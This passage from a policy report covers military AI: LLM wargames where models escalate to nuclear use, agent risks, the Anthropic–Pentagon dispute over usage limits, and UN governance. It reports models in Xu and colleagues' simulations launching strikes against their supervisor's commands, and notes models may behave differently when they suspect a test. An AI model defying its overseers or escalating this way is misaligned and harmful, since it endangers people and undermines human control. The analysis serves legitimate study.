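These rates are not directly comparable with Payne's much higher ones, because Jensen and colleagues ask for one decision, whereas Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average. If a model had an 8% chance of choosing a nuclear option on each turn, and the turns were independent, it would choose one at least once in about 74% of 16-turn games. With a 23% chance, it would do so in about 98%. Turns in a game are not independent, so this comparison is rough, but it shows that a model can rarely choose a nuclear option in single decisions and still choose one in most long crises.

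The evidence does not show that newer models are more restrained. In a 2025 study of 12 models by Xu and colleagues, which Fujimoto and Benz cite, better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices. The models included o1, which reasons at length before it answers. Both 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2 but used different versions of Claude and Gemini, so a change in behaviour could come from either the model or the test. Neither study includes models released in the second half of 2026.

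### From a game to a command post

The advice a general gets from a model depends partly on chance and on the wording of the prompt. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, which used a temperature of 1, all five runs of the same escalation prompt gave the same answer only 43% of the time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they advised North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate for three of them. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

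The rules of a game affect the results as much as the prompt does. Payne's games always had a winner, so a player about to lose at the deadline had little to gain from accepting defeat, whereas a real president who loses a border district still has a country to govern. Payne also acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they belonged to. His thresholds may exaggerate nuclear use as well. They are cumulative, and threatening a strategic strike ranks above tactical use, so a model that only made the threat would apparently count as having crossed the tactical threshold.

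Neither 2026 study had people play the same scenarios as the models. The models look extremely aggressive compared with governments, none of which has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but people playing a game may also take risks they would never take in office. Lamparth and colleagues were right to include experts, although experts in a game may act differently from leaders in a crisis.

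The models may also recognise that the crisis is simulated. Earlier research on safety testing found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model that treats the crisis as a game may sacrifice cities more readily than it would in a real command post. It may equally suspect a safety test and behave better than it would in real use. Researchers cannot tell which is happening from the transcripts alone.

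The studies suggest that a commander should not treat a single answer from a single model as a considered judgement. They do not show how likely a model would be to recommend nuclear use in a real war. Given the absence of concessions in Payne's games, military staffs could also test how often a model proposes ways to back down before buying it. If it rarely does, a leader who reads its list of options may not see any.

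AI agents increase the risk because they carry out tasks as well as propose them. Fujimoto and Benz, of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, write that defence contractors already sell command software that assigns tasks to drones automatically. The Pentagon's strategy for connecting sensors and commanders across its forces gives AI a central role in interpreting data and includes a plan to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. This does not mean that an agent would control nuclear weapons, but one with far more modest powers could still worsen a crisis by moving fuel, jamming a radar or sending surveillance drones along a border. Even if each step were routine, a rival might see them as preparations for an attack.

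In the simulations by Xu and colleagues, models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. The experiment gave them that power, which a real agent without access to launch systems would not have. Limiting an agent's permissions is therefore a more dependable safeguard than forbidding actions in its instructions. For an agent that manages logistics, the permissions that matter include making visible troop movements, which can alarm a rival as much as a weapon can.

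### When better information calms a crisis

The opposing view is that AI could reduce the ignorance behind many crises. Software that compares thousands of satellite images might show that the tanks near a border are on their annual exercise and have brought no field hospitals. An analyst working without it might reach the same conclusion two days later, after her government has mobilised. AI could also find the faulty sensor behind a false warning, or sort data faster and give leaders a few more minutes to decide.

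In the calculation above, if AI cut the daily false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days would fall from 45% to about 6%. But the remaining alarms would be more believable. If the chance of a real attack on a given day is 1 in 10,000 and the system detects 99% of attacks, an alarm has about a 1% chance of being real at the old rate and about a 9% chance at the new one. Leaders would have more reason to act on an alarm that is still probably false. They would have to be more than ten times as likely to act on each alarm to cancel out the benefit. That seems unlikely if they know the numbers, but possible if they hear only that the new system is much more accurate.

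The same information can reassure one country and frighten another. If country A can see that country B's mobile missiles are still in their garages, A has less reason to panic, but B knows that A can also see where to aim. Information about whether an attack has begun is therefore safer than information about where every launcher is, although one satellite network may provide both.

Saving eight minutes on analysis helps only if leaders use the time for a phone call or a second check rather than an earlier strike. AI is most likely to help when early warning draws on independent sensors and leaders can wait before acting. It is least likely to help states that fear losing their weapons in the first half hour of an attack.

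### AI in nuclear command

Most nuclear-armed states agree that a person should make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having made some form of this commitment, all except Israel and North Korea.

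The American and Chinese commitment is narrow, because software could still estimate how many missiles are coming and rank the possible responses. Errors in those estimates or rankings could determine the decision without either country breaking its commitment. Outsiders also can't easily check how widely such software is used. A SIPRI survey by Lora Saalman found that China and India have released little official information about their nuclear command structures, while the United States has historically published a great deal, according to a summary in the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *E-newsletter of the European Network of Independent Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Think Tanks* (2026).

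On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly went further in its non-binding resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demanded human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies ruling out systems that start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico introduced the draft.

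The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), six nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea) voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

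Their reasons differed. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered also on behalf of Britain and the United States, objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. The objection has some merit, because the only benefits the resolution mentions concern nuclear disarmament, and it leaves out the possibility that AI could make warning systems more reliable. But the three governments also repeated their commitment to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. That commitment is broader than the American and Chinese formula and close to what the resolution demands, so the missing benefits only partly explain the vote.

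Mennesson and Harjani suggest that nuclear-armed states also wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. They report that Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly did, and that China's reasons for abstaining resembled those of the Western states. Pakistan argued that the resolution left out risks beyond command systems and overlooked differences in how states manage these systems and what they disclose. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes an American warning about "a global governance regime", but the United States was objecting to a separate resolution on military AI in general.

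Some supporters also had reservations. Zimbabwe (2025) stressed that its vote for human control was not a licence to use nuclear weapons. Human control removes one danger, but a person can still order a nuclear strike on false information or out of anger.

The Assembly put the subject on its agenda for 2026. States met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June, and Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes the meeting as the first of its kind under UN auspices. On 19 October India told the disarmament committee that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). The United States argued that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. It is unclear whether the Assembly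 voted on a successor to resolution 80/23.

At a conference in early December, 75 states that support the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep those weapons under full human control, and warned about AI in command systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026), a report in Telugu.

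## Civilian models in the hands of militaries and armed groups

The models that played nuclear-armed leaders in Payne's games were commercial products sold mainly for writing, programming and answering questions. Armed forces get much of their AI from the same companies. Militaries adapt civilian software, sign contracts for general-purpose models and download published models. Sometimes their staff start using a chatbot before anyone has approved it.

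### How civilian AI reaches an army

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to find people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. Google supplied image-recognition software based on TensorFlow, a toolkit it had already released to the public. Such software is fairly easy to adapt, because engineers can retrain a network built for everyday photographs to work on aerial images, using far fewer labelled examples than they would need to train one from scratch.

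In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested the company's work on Maven, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Other contractors took over, and Maven grew into the platform that American staff queried through Claude during the exercise in Morocco. Google's withdrawal may have delayed the project but did not stop it. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

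Contracts for general-purpose models came later. In July 2025 four American companies signed agreements with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million each, according to a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho. The briefing, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the reported uses of Anthropic's Claude. A company that sells access to a model can write limits on its use into the contract, and can sometimes build them into the software.

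A developer loses most of that influence when it publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then download the model, retrain it and run it on their own computers. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them at an academy of the People's Liberation Army, described ChatBIT, a military chatbot they had built on Meta's Llama. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce them on a copy in China. Later that year Meta allowed American security agencies and their contractors to use Llama, and Scale AI announced a version called Defense Llama. Using public data up to 2024, Simmons-Edler and colleagues classify both chatbots as demonstrated rather than deployed.

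Informal use is the hardest to count. In September 2023 the US Space Force, worried about data security, told its staff to stop using web-based chatbots for work until it had approved them. An officer who pastes a draft order into a public chatbot sends it to a private company. If an error in the answer ends up in the final order, investigators may never trace it, because nobody recorded the chatbot's use. An approved tool can keep such records, but only if staff find it good enough to use.

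### What a civilian safety test leaves out

Developers test whether civilian models reveal private data, encourage self-harm or help users build weapons. They also publish the models' scores on exams and programming tasks. An officer planning a convoy's route needs different information, such as how often the model reports a bridge that does not exist.

Two models might each refuse 99% of dangerous requests, and so look equally safe, even though one includes a nonexistent bridge in 1 of 50 route plans and the other in 1 of 500. A staff that drafts 200 plans a week would get about four such errors a week from the first model and about one every two and a half weeks from the second.

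The military version may also lack safeguards that the civilian version has. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the differences for Claude. Anthropic's commercial version has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national-security users, only records a risk score for each prompt and cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. Its limits on military use are therefore contractual promises that it cannot enforce or even monitor.

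Removing safeguards can be reasonable. In 2025, for example, the commercial version refused some prompts from scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But once a developer changes what a model refuses, earlier tests of its refusals no longer apply.

The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. These tests are much closer to what an army needs than a civilian safety score is. Without published error rates, however, outsiders cannot tell how well Claude performs any of these tasks. The testers also start again with every upgrade, because Anthropic replaces the whole model.

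### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage limits and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

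The Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, wanted no exceptions. ("Department of War" is now a secondary name for the Department of Defense.) In January 2026 his AI strategy had required officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would have a veto over the Department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because declaring the company a supply-chain risk treats Claude as too dangerous to use, while invoking the Act treats it as essential.

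Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. The formal decision of 3 March relied on two laws. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

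Michael's official reasons included the risk that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government then argued that a future version might be "poisoned".

Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, according to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), published by the conservative website RedState. Before the sanctions, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude.

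Two courts then reached different results. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the sanctions in March and ruled against them on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the law at issue required a risk of sabotage by an adversary. She did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude, and said the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

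On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one. It rests on a 2018 supply-chain security law that covers technology somebody may "manipulate". The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that motive does not matter. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law also required malicious intent.

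The D.C. Circuit majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear a refusal during an operation. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. This appears to be the CDC case. If so, it shows that the commercial version refused some requests, which is weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in a war.

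On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Unless Anthropic wins, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

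The parties still disagree about what the limits were. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. But RedState's account of the September ruling lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic permitted. Michael also said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", although CNBC has reported that the Pentagon used it to support operations against Iran after the talks collapsed. Both could be true if that use had ended by November.

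### What other companies accepted

Harris and Cho report that by 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had reached agreements with xAI, Google and six other technology companies to use their AI on its classified systems. Hegseth's January order implies that these agreements allow any lawful use, though a company could still add technical safeguards.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon in late February, just as the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. Amodei runs a competitor and was directly involved in the dispute, so his judgement is poor evidence of how well the safeguard works.

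Some employees of OpenAI and Google disagreed with their employers' approach, and in March they filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic.

### Who should set the limits?

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* summarizes the disagreement between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic holds that Claude is not ready for certain uses and that a customer must agree to avoid them. The Pentagon holds that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do.

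The Pentagon's position has a democratic basis. Voters can remove a government, and courts and legislatures can restrain it, while a company's managers answer mainly to its shareholders. The position also has a practical basis, because if eight suppliers each set their own limits, a commander has to remember which tasks each model may be used for. Michael claims that Anthropic's leaders wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time to request exceptions. That would work terribly in combat, but Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

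Developers know things about their products that a customer may not. A use can be legal even if the product isn't capable of it. For example, a tyre maker can refuse to supply car tyres for an aircraft even if no law forbids fitting them. Anthropic also accepted that the Pentagon could take its business elsewhere, and repeatedly offered to help it switch.

The two limits need different treatment. The limit on autonomous weapons depends largely on reliability, which evaluators can measure, so the two sides could have agreed to lift it once the error rate fell below a set level. The limit on surveillance would make sense even for a flawless model, because the concern is partly what a government could do with it. A legislature should settle that political question, but Anthropic's difficulty was that the legislature had not yet updated the law.

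Katsas treated Claude's unpredictability as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude it, while Anthropic treated it as a reason to keep Claude from controlling weapons. "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable," Katsas said at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so replacing it with another company's model would not solve the problem of unpredictability.

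It is probably fairest for either side to be free to walk away. The Pentagon went further and tried to stop its contractors from dealing with Anthropic. In October, 17 former senior security officials argued that developers will not build in safeguards if the Pentagon can penalise them this way for any it dislikes, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. This is a prediction, and the other companies may have had their own reasons for accepting the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic could at least afford to refuse them, unlike a start-up with one large defence customer. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

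### SIPRI's study of civilian AI

Small companies may not consider such limits at all. In consultations for SIPRI, small and medium-sized firms commonly said that dual use was rarely a top priority and that they felt far less equipped to deal with it than the large AI companies. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) is based partly on six closed-door meetings with companies, but it does not give the number of firms that answered this way. Firms that attend such meetings are probably more interested in the subject than most, so the average firm may pay even less attention to it.

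The study, which SIPRI carried out with the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, describes three ways in which civilian AI can threaten peace:

- Misuse: someone deliberately uses a system in a way that its creators did not intend and would find harmful. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, for example, a fake recording appeared to show a candidate discussing electoral fraud. Researchers still dispute whether it affected the result.
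- Accident: a system does harm that nobody intended, either by failing or by working as designed. As chatbots fill the internet with errors, people may trust public information less, and a government may then struggle to calm them after a major cyberattack.
- Structural change: the spread of AI alters economies and the balance of power. Job losses could lead to unrest, and freely available models could change how countries compete in military technology.

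The definition of misuse depends on what the model's creator wanted. If an army connected Claude to an autonomous weapon, that would be misuse, because Anthropic objects, but using a model from a more willing company would not be, even though the people in the weapon's path would face the same danger. A definition based on effects would serve international security better.

Experts from government, universities, civil society and industry rated their concern about various misuses from 0 to 5. Boulanin and colleagues report that experts disagree about how likely and how severe the dangers are. Such ratings can help set priorities, but they measure concern rather than how often misuse occurs.

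They propose "responsible innovation" as a remedy, meaning that developers look for possible harms early and work to reduce them. They acknowledge that companies will not do this well enough without government intervention, and one of their own examples supports this. The Chinese company DJI, which leads the commercial drone market, has publicly opposed the use of its products as weapons, yet armies have used them on a massive scale, above all in Ukraine.

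### What armed groups have done so far

Armed groups have used civilian drones for years. In 2016 and 2017, Islamic State fighters dropped small bombs from commercial drones during the battle for Mosul. People flew those drones by remote control, so the attacks show how easily an armed group can obtain civilian technology, but they aren't evidence that it used AI. Newer civilian drones can navigate by themselves and track people or objects. Boulanin and colleagues write that both states and non-state groups have quickly adopted such features for military use, though their main example is the war in Ukraine, where states do most of the fighting.

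Propaganda is another documented use. In 2024 Islamic State supporters published news bulletins with AI-generated presenters. The bulletins were cheap to make, but their low cost is weak evidence that they won the group any recruits.

The best-documented case of a general-purpose model being used to help carry out attacks involves criminals. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a group had used its model Claude to choose which data to steal, set ransom amounts and write threatening notes. An armed group could use the same methods to raise money or attack a power company. Anthropic has access to the records behind its account, but it also decides which cases to publish.

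Some dangers have been shown only in experiments. In 2022, researchers used a drug-discovery model to design toxic molecules, including known nerve agents. An armed group would still have to obtain the ingredients, make the substance without poisoning itself and find a way to spread it. Warnings that armed groups will develop pathogens with AI or launch swarms of autonomous drones are forecasts, even when they are based on experiments.

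In the near future, armed groups are most likely to use AI that they can buy in a shop or download for free. A company that notices abuse can close an account on its own servers, but it cannot take back a drone it has sold or a model that someone has copied to a laptop.

### Does military use endanger open research?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that the gap between civilian and military AI is unusually small, so governments will treat ordinary civilian research as a security matter. They expect limits on what researchers may publish and where they may travel. They fear that military funding will bring secrecy into university laboratories and draw researchers away from open work.

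Export restrictions on AI hardware already existed when they wrote, and they predicted similar controls on software. In June 2026 the US government reportedly placed export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted them 18 days later. This fits the prediction but is weak evidence of a threat to open science, because both were commercial models whose weights Anthropic had not published. Military funding has also supported open research. The internet grew out of a Pentagon project, and DARPA's public races in the 2000s helped start the self-driving car industry.

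To avoid regulating ordinary research, Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose extra oversight only for military systems that meet two conditions. The system must depend on machine learning that brings risks such as misidentifying targets, and it must contribute to decisions about lethal force with some autonomy. A system can meet both conditions even if a person approves its output, so the proposal covers software that proposes targets, such as Maven, which the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons appears to leave out.

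General-purpose models make this boundary harder to apply. A staff officer could use Claude to summarise repair records in the morning and to rank targets in the afternoon, and only the second use would cross the boundary. Anthropic can't see the prompts, so only the army, which the rule is meant to constrain, would know. Outside inspectors would need access to the army's records of use.

A university team that improves an open model such as Llama falls outside the proposed boundary, which protects its freedom to publish. But a foreign army can then download the improved model and use it to build a targeting aid, and the rule applies to that army only if its own government adopts it. The proposed rule could work as a limit on what armies deploy, but it cannot keep civilian research from reaching them.

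## What disarmament research institutes do

Disarmament research institutes study weapons and the agreements that might limit them, and offer the results to governments and the public. They do not build weapons or negotiate treaties. They work on questions that armies and their suppliers leave open, such as how one country's military software affects other countries. Armies have little interest in showing outsiders how they use AI, and the companies that supply them mostly want to know whether the product works for the customer.

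Several other kinds of organisation work nearby:

| Body | Works for | Main activity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament research institute | Governments in general, and the public | Studies, exercises and training | UNIDIR, SIPRI |
| Defence ministry laboratory | Its own armed forces | Developing and testing military technology, often in secret | Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory |
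| Civilian AI safety institute | Its own government | Testing general-purpose models for dangerous abilities | Britain's AI Security Institute |
| Campaign group | Its cause | Pressing for a particular outcome | Stop Killer Robots |
| UN disarmament office | The UN Secretary-General and member states | Supporting negotiations and existing treaties | Office for Disarmament Affairs |

The line between disarmament research and campaigning is not perfectly sharp. On the web page of UNIDIR's new AI centre, its director asks whether "we" are going to let machines target and kill humans, a question a campaigner might also ask.

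### UNIDIR and SIPRI

UNIDIR has worked in Geneva since 1980. The United Nations describes it as an autonomous institution for independent research, whose studies should help negotiations and let every state take part in them on an informed basis. According to a later United Nations document, member states defended that autonomy in 2012 and 2013 against a proposal to merge the UN's research and training bodies. The document also warned that autonomy without secure funding was "an illusion".

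The funding is still insecure. UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026) puts its income at $12.7 million in 2025, down from $14.3 million the year before. The UN's regular budget supplied about 6% of its 2025 income, mainly for the salaries of the director and one other senior official. Nearly all the rest came from 44 voluntary donors. UNIDIR had 77 posts, about 20 of them in the programme that covers AI, cyber security and quantum technology.

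SIPRI is older and does not belong to the UN. Sweden's parliament set it up in 1966 as an independent foundation. The Swedish government gives it an annual grant, and other governments and foundations fund particular projects. Diplomats and journalists know it best for its yearbook and its databases on military spending and the arms trade.

SIPRI's arms-trade figures depend on major weapons being hard to hide. Its researchers collect public reports of deliveries and assign each type of weapon a fixed value based on its production cost, so a donated tank counts as much as the same tank sold. This method works well for ships and aircraft but would work badly for AI, because an army can download a new targeting program without anyone outside noticing.

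### Surveys, closed meetings and simulated crises

The institutes mostly produce written studies, but UNIDIR also collects its own data. In 2025 it ran eight surveys with more than 6,700 respondents on why people join and leave armed groups.

Disarmament research institutes hold closed meetings so that officials can talk without making a public commitment. Many of these meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. UNIDIR reports that in 2025 it held four closed dialogues on weapons of mass destruction with officials and experts from every country in the Middle East. The confidentiality that gets these people to meet also prevents outsiders from checking what the meetings achieve.

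In a tabletop exercise, participants act out a crisis in a meeting. The organisers give each player a role and a starting situation, add new events at intervals, such as a power grid failure, and record whom the players contact and where they get stuck. UNIDIR helped run a simulation in which more than 130 officials from some 80 states tried out a new directory of national contacts for cyber incidents. Such an exercise can reveal a wrong telephone number or an unclear chain of command, but not how the same people would act in a real attack.

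Disarmament research institutes also train diplomats, which may matter as much as their other work. A small delegation in Geneva often has one diplomat covering nuclear weapons, landmines, cyber security and AI. In 2025 UNIDIR and the UN disarmament office trained 47 diplomats from 44 states and delegations in an introductory course.

Occasionally a study leads to a concrete proposal. UNIDIR's research on small armed sea drones led to a proposal to change which weapons states report to the UN Register of Conventional Arms, for which UNIDIR was technical adviser. The change would need states' agreement, because they decide what goes into the register.

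The institutes have no legal power over anyone. They cannot see classified tests unless an army lets them, and they cannot make a company hand over its records. When UNIDIR studied security spending in Kenya, it found irregular reports, poor tracking of expenditure and secretive institutions, and it could publish those findings but not order anyone to disclose their accounts.

### Seismologists and the nuclear test ban

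The best precedent for technical research that helps prepare a disarmament treaty comes from seismology. An underground nuclear explosion sends waves through the Earth that stations thousands of kilometres away can record. For years, governments argued over whether such stations could reliably distinguish small explosions from earthquakes. In July 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could jointly detect and identify these events.

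Seismic stations record when waves from an event arrive. The event has four unknowns (latitude, longitude, depth and time), so arrival times from four stations are enough in principle to locate it, and more stations reduce the error. An event 50 km down cannot be a bomb, because nobody can drill that deep. For shallow events, seismologists compare the waves that travel along the surface with those that travel through the Earth's interior. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, while in an earthquake rock slips along a fault. As a result, when the two produce equally strong waves through the interior, the explosion usually produces weaker surface waves.

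The experts designed a network and common data formats, then tested them in large international trials in 1984 and 1991. A third trial began in January 1995 with a prototype data centre near Washington. By then negotiations on a treaty had started, and the negotiators could adopt a working design. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for 170 seismic stations, as well as sensors for sound and radioactive particles. The treaty has still not entered into force, but its network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

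The group succeeded partly because it had a narrow question that measurements could answer. Its members also came from governments on both sides of the Cold War, which made it harder for those governments to dismiss the results. And earthquakes let the experts test the network every day without exploding any bombs. None of this was enough to produce a ban. Full negotiations began only in 1994, after the Cold War had ended, but the experts were ready for them.

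Military AI lacks most of these conditions. No station abroad can record whether a drone needs its operator's approval to attack. States have not agreed on what to measure. Software also changes quickly, so a method that took 20 years to perfect might apply to systems that no longer exist.

Military AI has no equivalent group of experts either. The UN appointed a 40-member scientific panel on AI in early 2026, but Bruun and colleagues report that its mandate covers only non-military uses. States still use such groups for nuclear weapons, and UNIDIR mentions a recently established one on verifying nuclear disarmament. The practice that would transfer most easily to AI is testing shared procedures before states sign a treaty, as the cyber contacts exercise did on a small scale.

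### How military AI reached the General Assembly

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239, which asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. Many governments had no settled view to send. Afina and Persi Paoli (2025) describe a briefing note they wrote at UNIDIR to help states prepare their answers by the deadline of 11 April 2025. UNIDIR also held its first global conference on AI, security and ethics in March 2025.

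Only 31 states answered, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons in 2024. Bruun and colleagues take this as a sign that states have better-developed positions on autonomous weapons. The Secretary-General's report of June 2025 summarised the answers and recommended a dedicated UN process on military AI. Six months later the Assembly took a modest step towards one with resolution 80/58, which scheduled three days of informal exchanges in Geneva.

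| Text | For | Against | Abstained | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, committee vote, November 2024 (later resolution 79/239) | 165 | 2 | 6 | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| Military AI, Assembly vote, December 2025 (resolution 80/58) | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, Assembly vote, December 2025 (resolution 80/57) | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against |

Overall support for the texts on military AI hardly changed, but the United States, Israel and Burundi joined Russia and North Korea in opposing them. The United States also moved to opposing the text on autonomous weapons, after voting in favour in 2024. Bruun and colleagues attribute that change partly to the new administration in Washington and greater international tension. According to the United Nations, China neither opposed the military AI text nor abstained on it, although it did abstain on autonomous weapons.

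The exchanges in June 2026 were open to companies, academics and campaigners as well as states. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), a commentary from a security-policy centre in Geneva, suggests that they could lead to a permanent forum that brings the scattered discussions together, but that this would probably be difficult because the great powers are reluctant to make rules jointly.

In October the Assembly's disarmament committee returned to the subject. According to PressAfrik, the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, insisted on human control over AI in weapons. It is unclear how the committee and the Assembly then voted on military AI.

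### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in the Netherlands in February 2023. The same two countries sponsored both UN resolutions on military AI, so the summits gave diplomats a place to try out language before putting it to a vote.

The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action". It calls for armed forces to use AI responsibly throughout its life cycle and in line with international law, according to the text in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*. Sixty-one countries endorsed it. Another 30, including China, sent government representatives but did not endorse it, according to johansen.se's *Global powers are grappling with ‘responsible’ use of military AI*. The blueprint is not legally binding, and a government could endorse it without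 changing how its armed forces buy or use AI.

Before the third summit, in February 2026, UNIDIR consulted governments in Europe, Latin America, Africa and the Middle East. Such consultations involve countries that would otherwise hear about a text only once it was nearly finished. The next summit is due in Nairobi in April 2027. Some states told the Secretary-General that initiatives outside the UN, though useful, could split the discussion and weaken more inclusive efforts.

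### Fourteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The talks on autonomous weapons have produced far more detailed texts than the discussions of military AI in general. By 2025 most states in the Geneva talks supported the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but they disagreed about whether existing law already required such control. Austria and Pakistan argued that the law of war implies it, while the United States called it useful guidance but not an existing legal requirement.

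SIPRI has studied what the law of war already requires and how states could ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Support for that two-part approach has grown, but the studies may not be the reason, since governments and the International Committee of the Red Cross had promoted similar ideas.

*Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times) reports that before the November 2026 conference extended the talks by two years, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules. The members agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord. Izumi Nakamitsu, who heads the UN disarmament office, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it might fall short. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

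Under the consensus rule, any one of the 128 member countries can block an agreement. States could move the talks to the General Assembly, which decides by vote, or negotiate outside the UN, as they did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. An autonomous weapons treaty without them could still influence what other armies buy, but it would not bind several of the countries most able to build such weapons.

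### The Centre of Excellence

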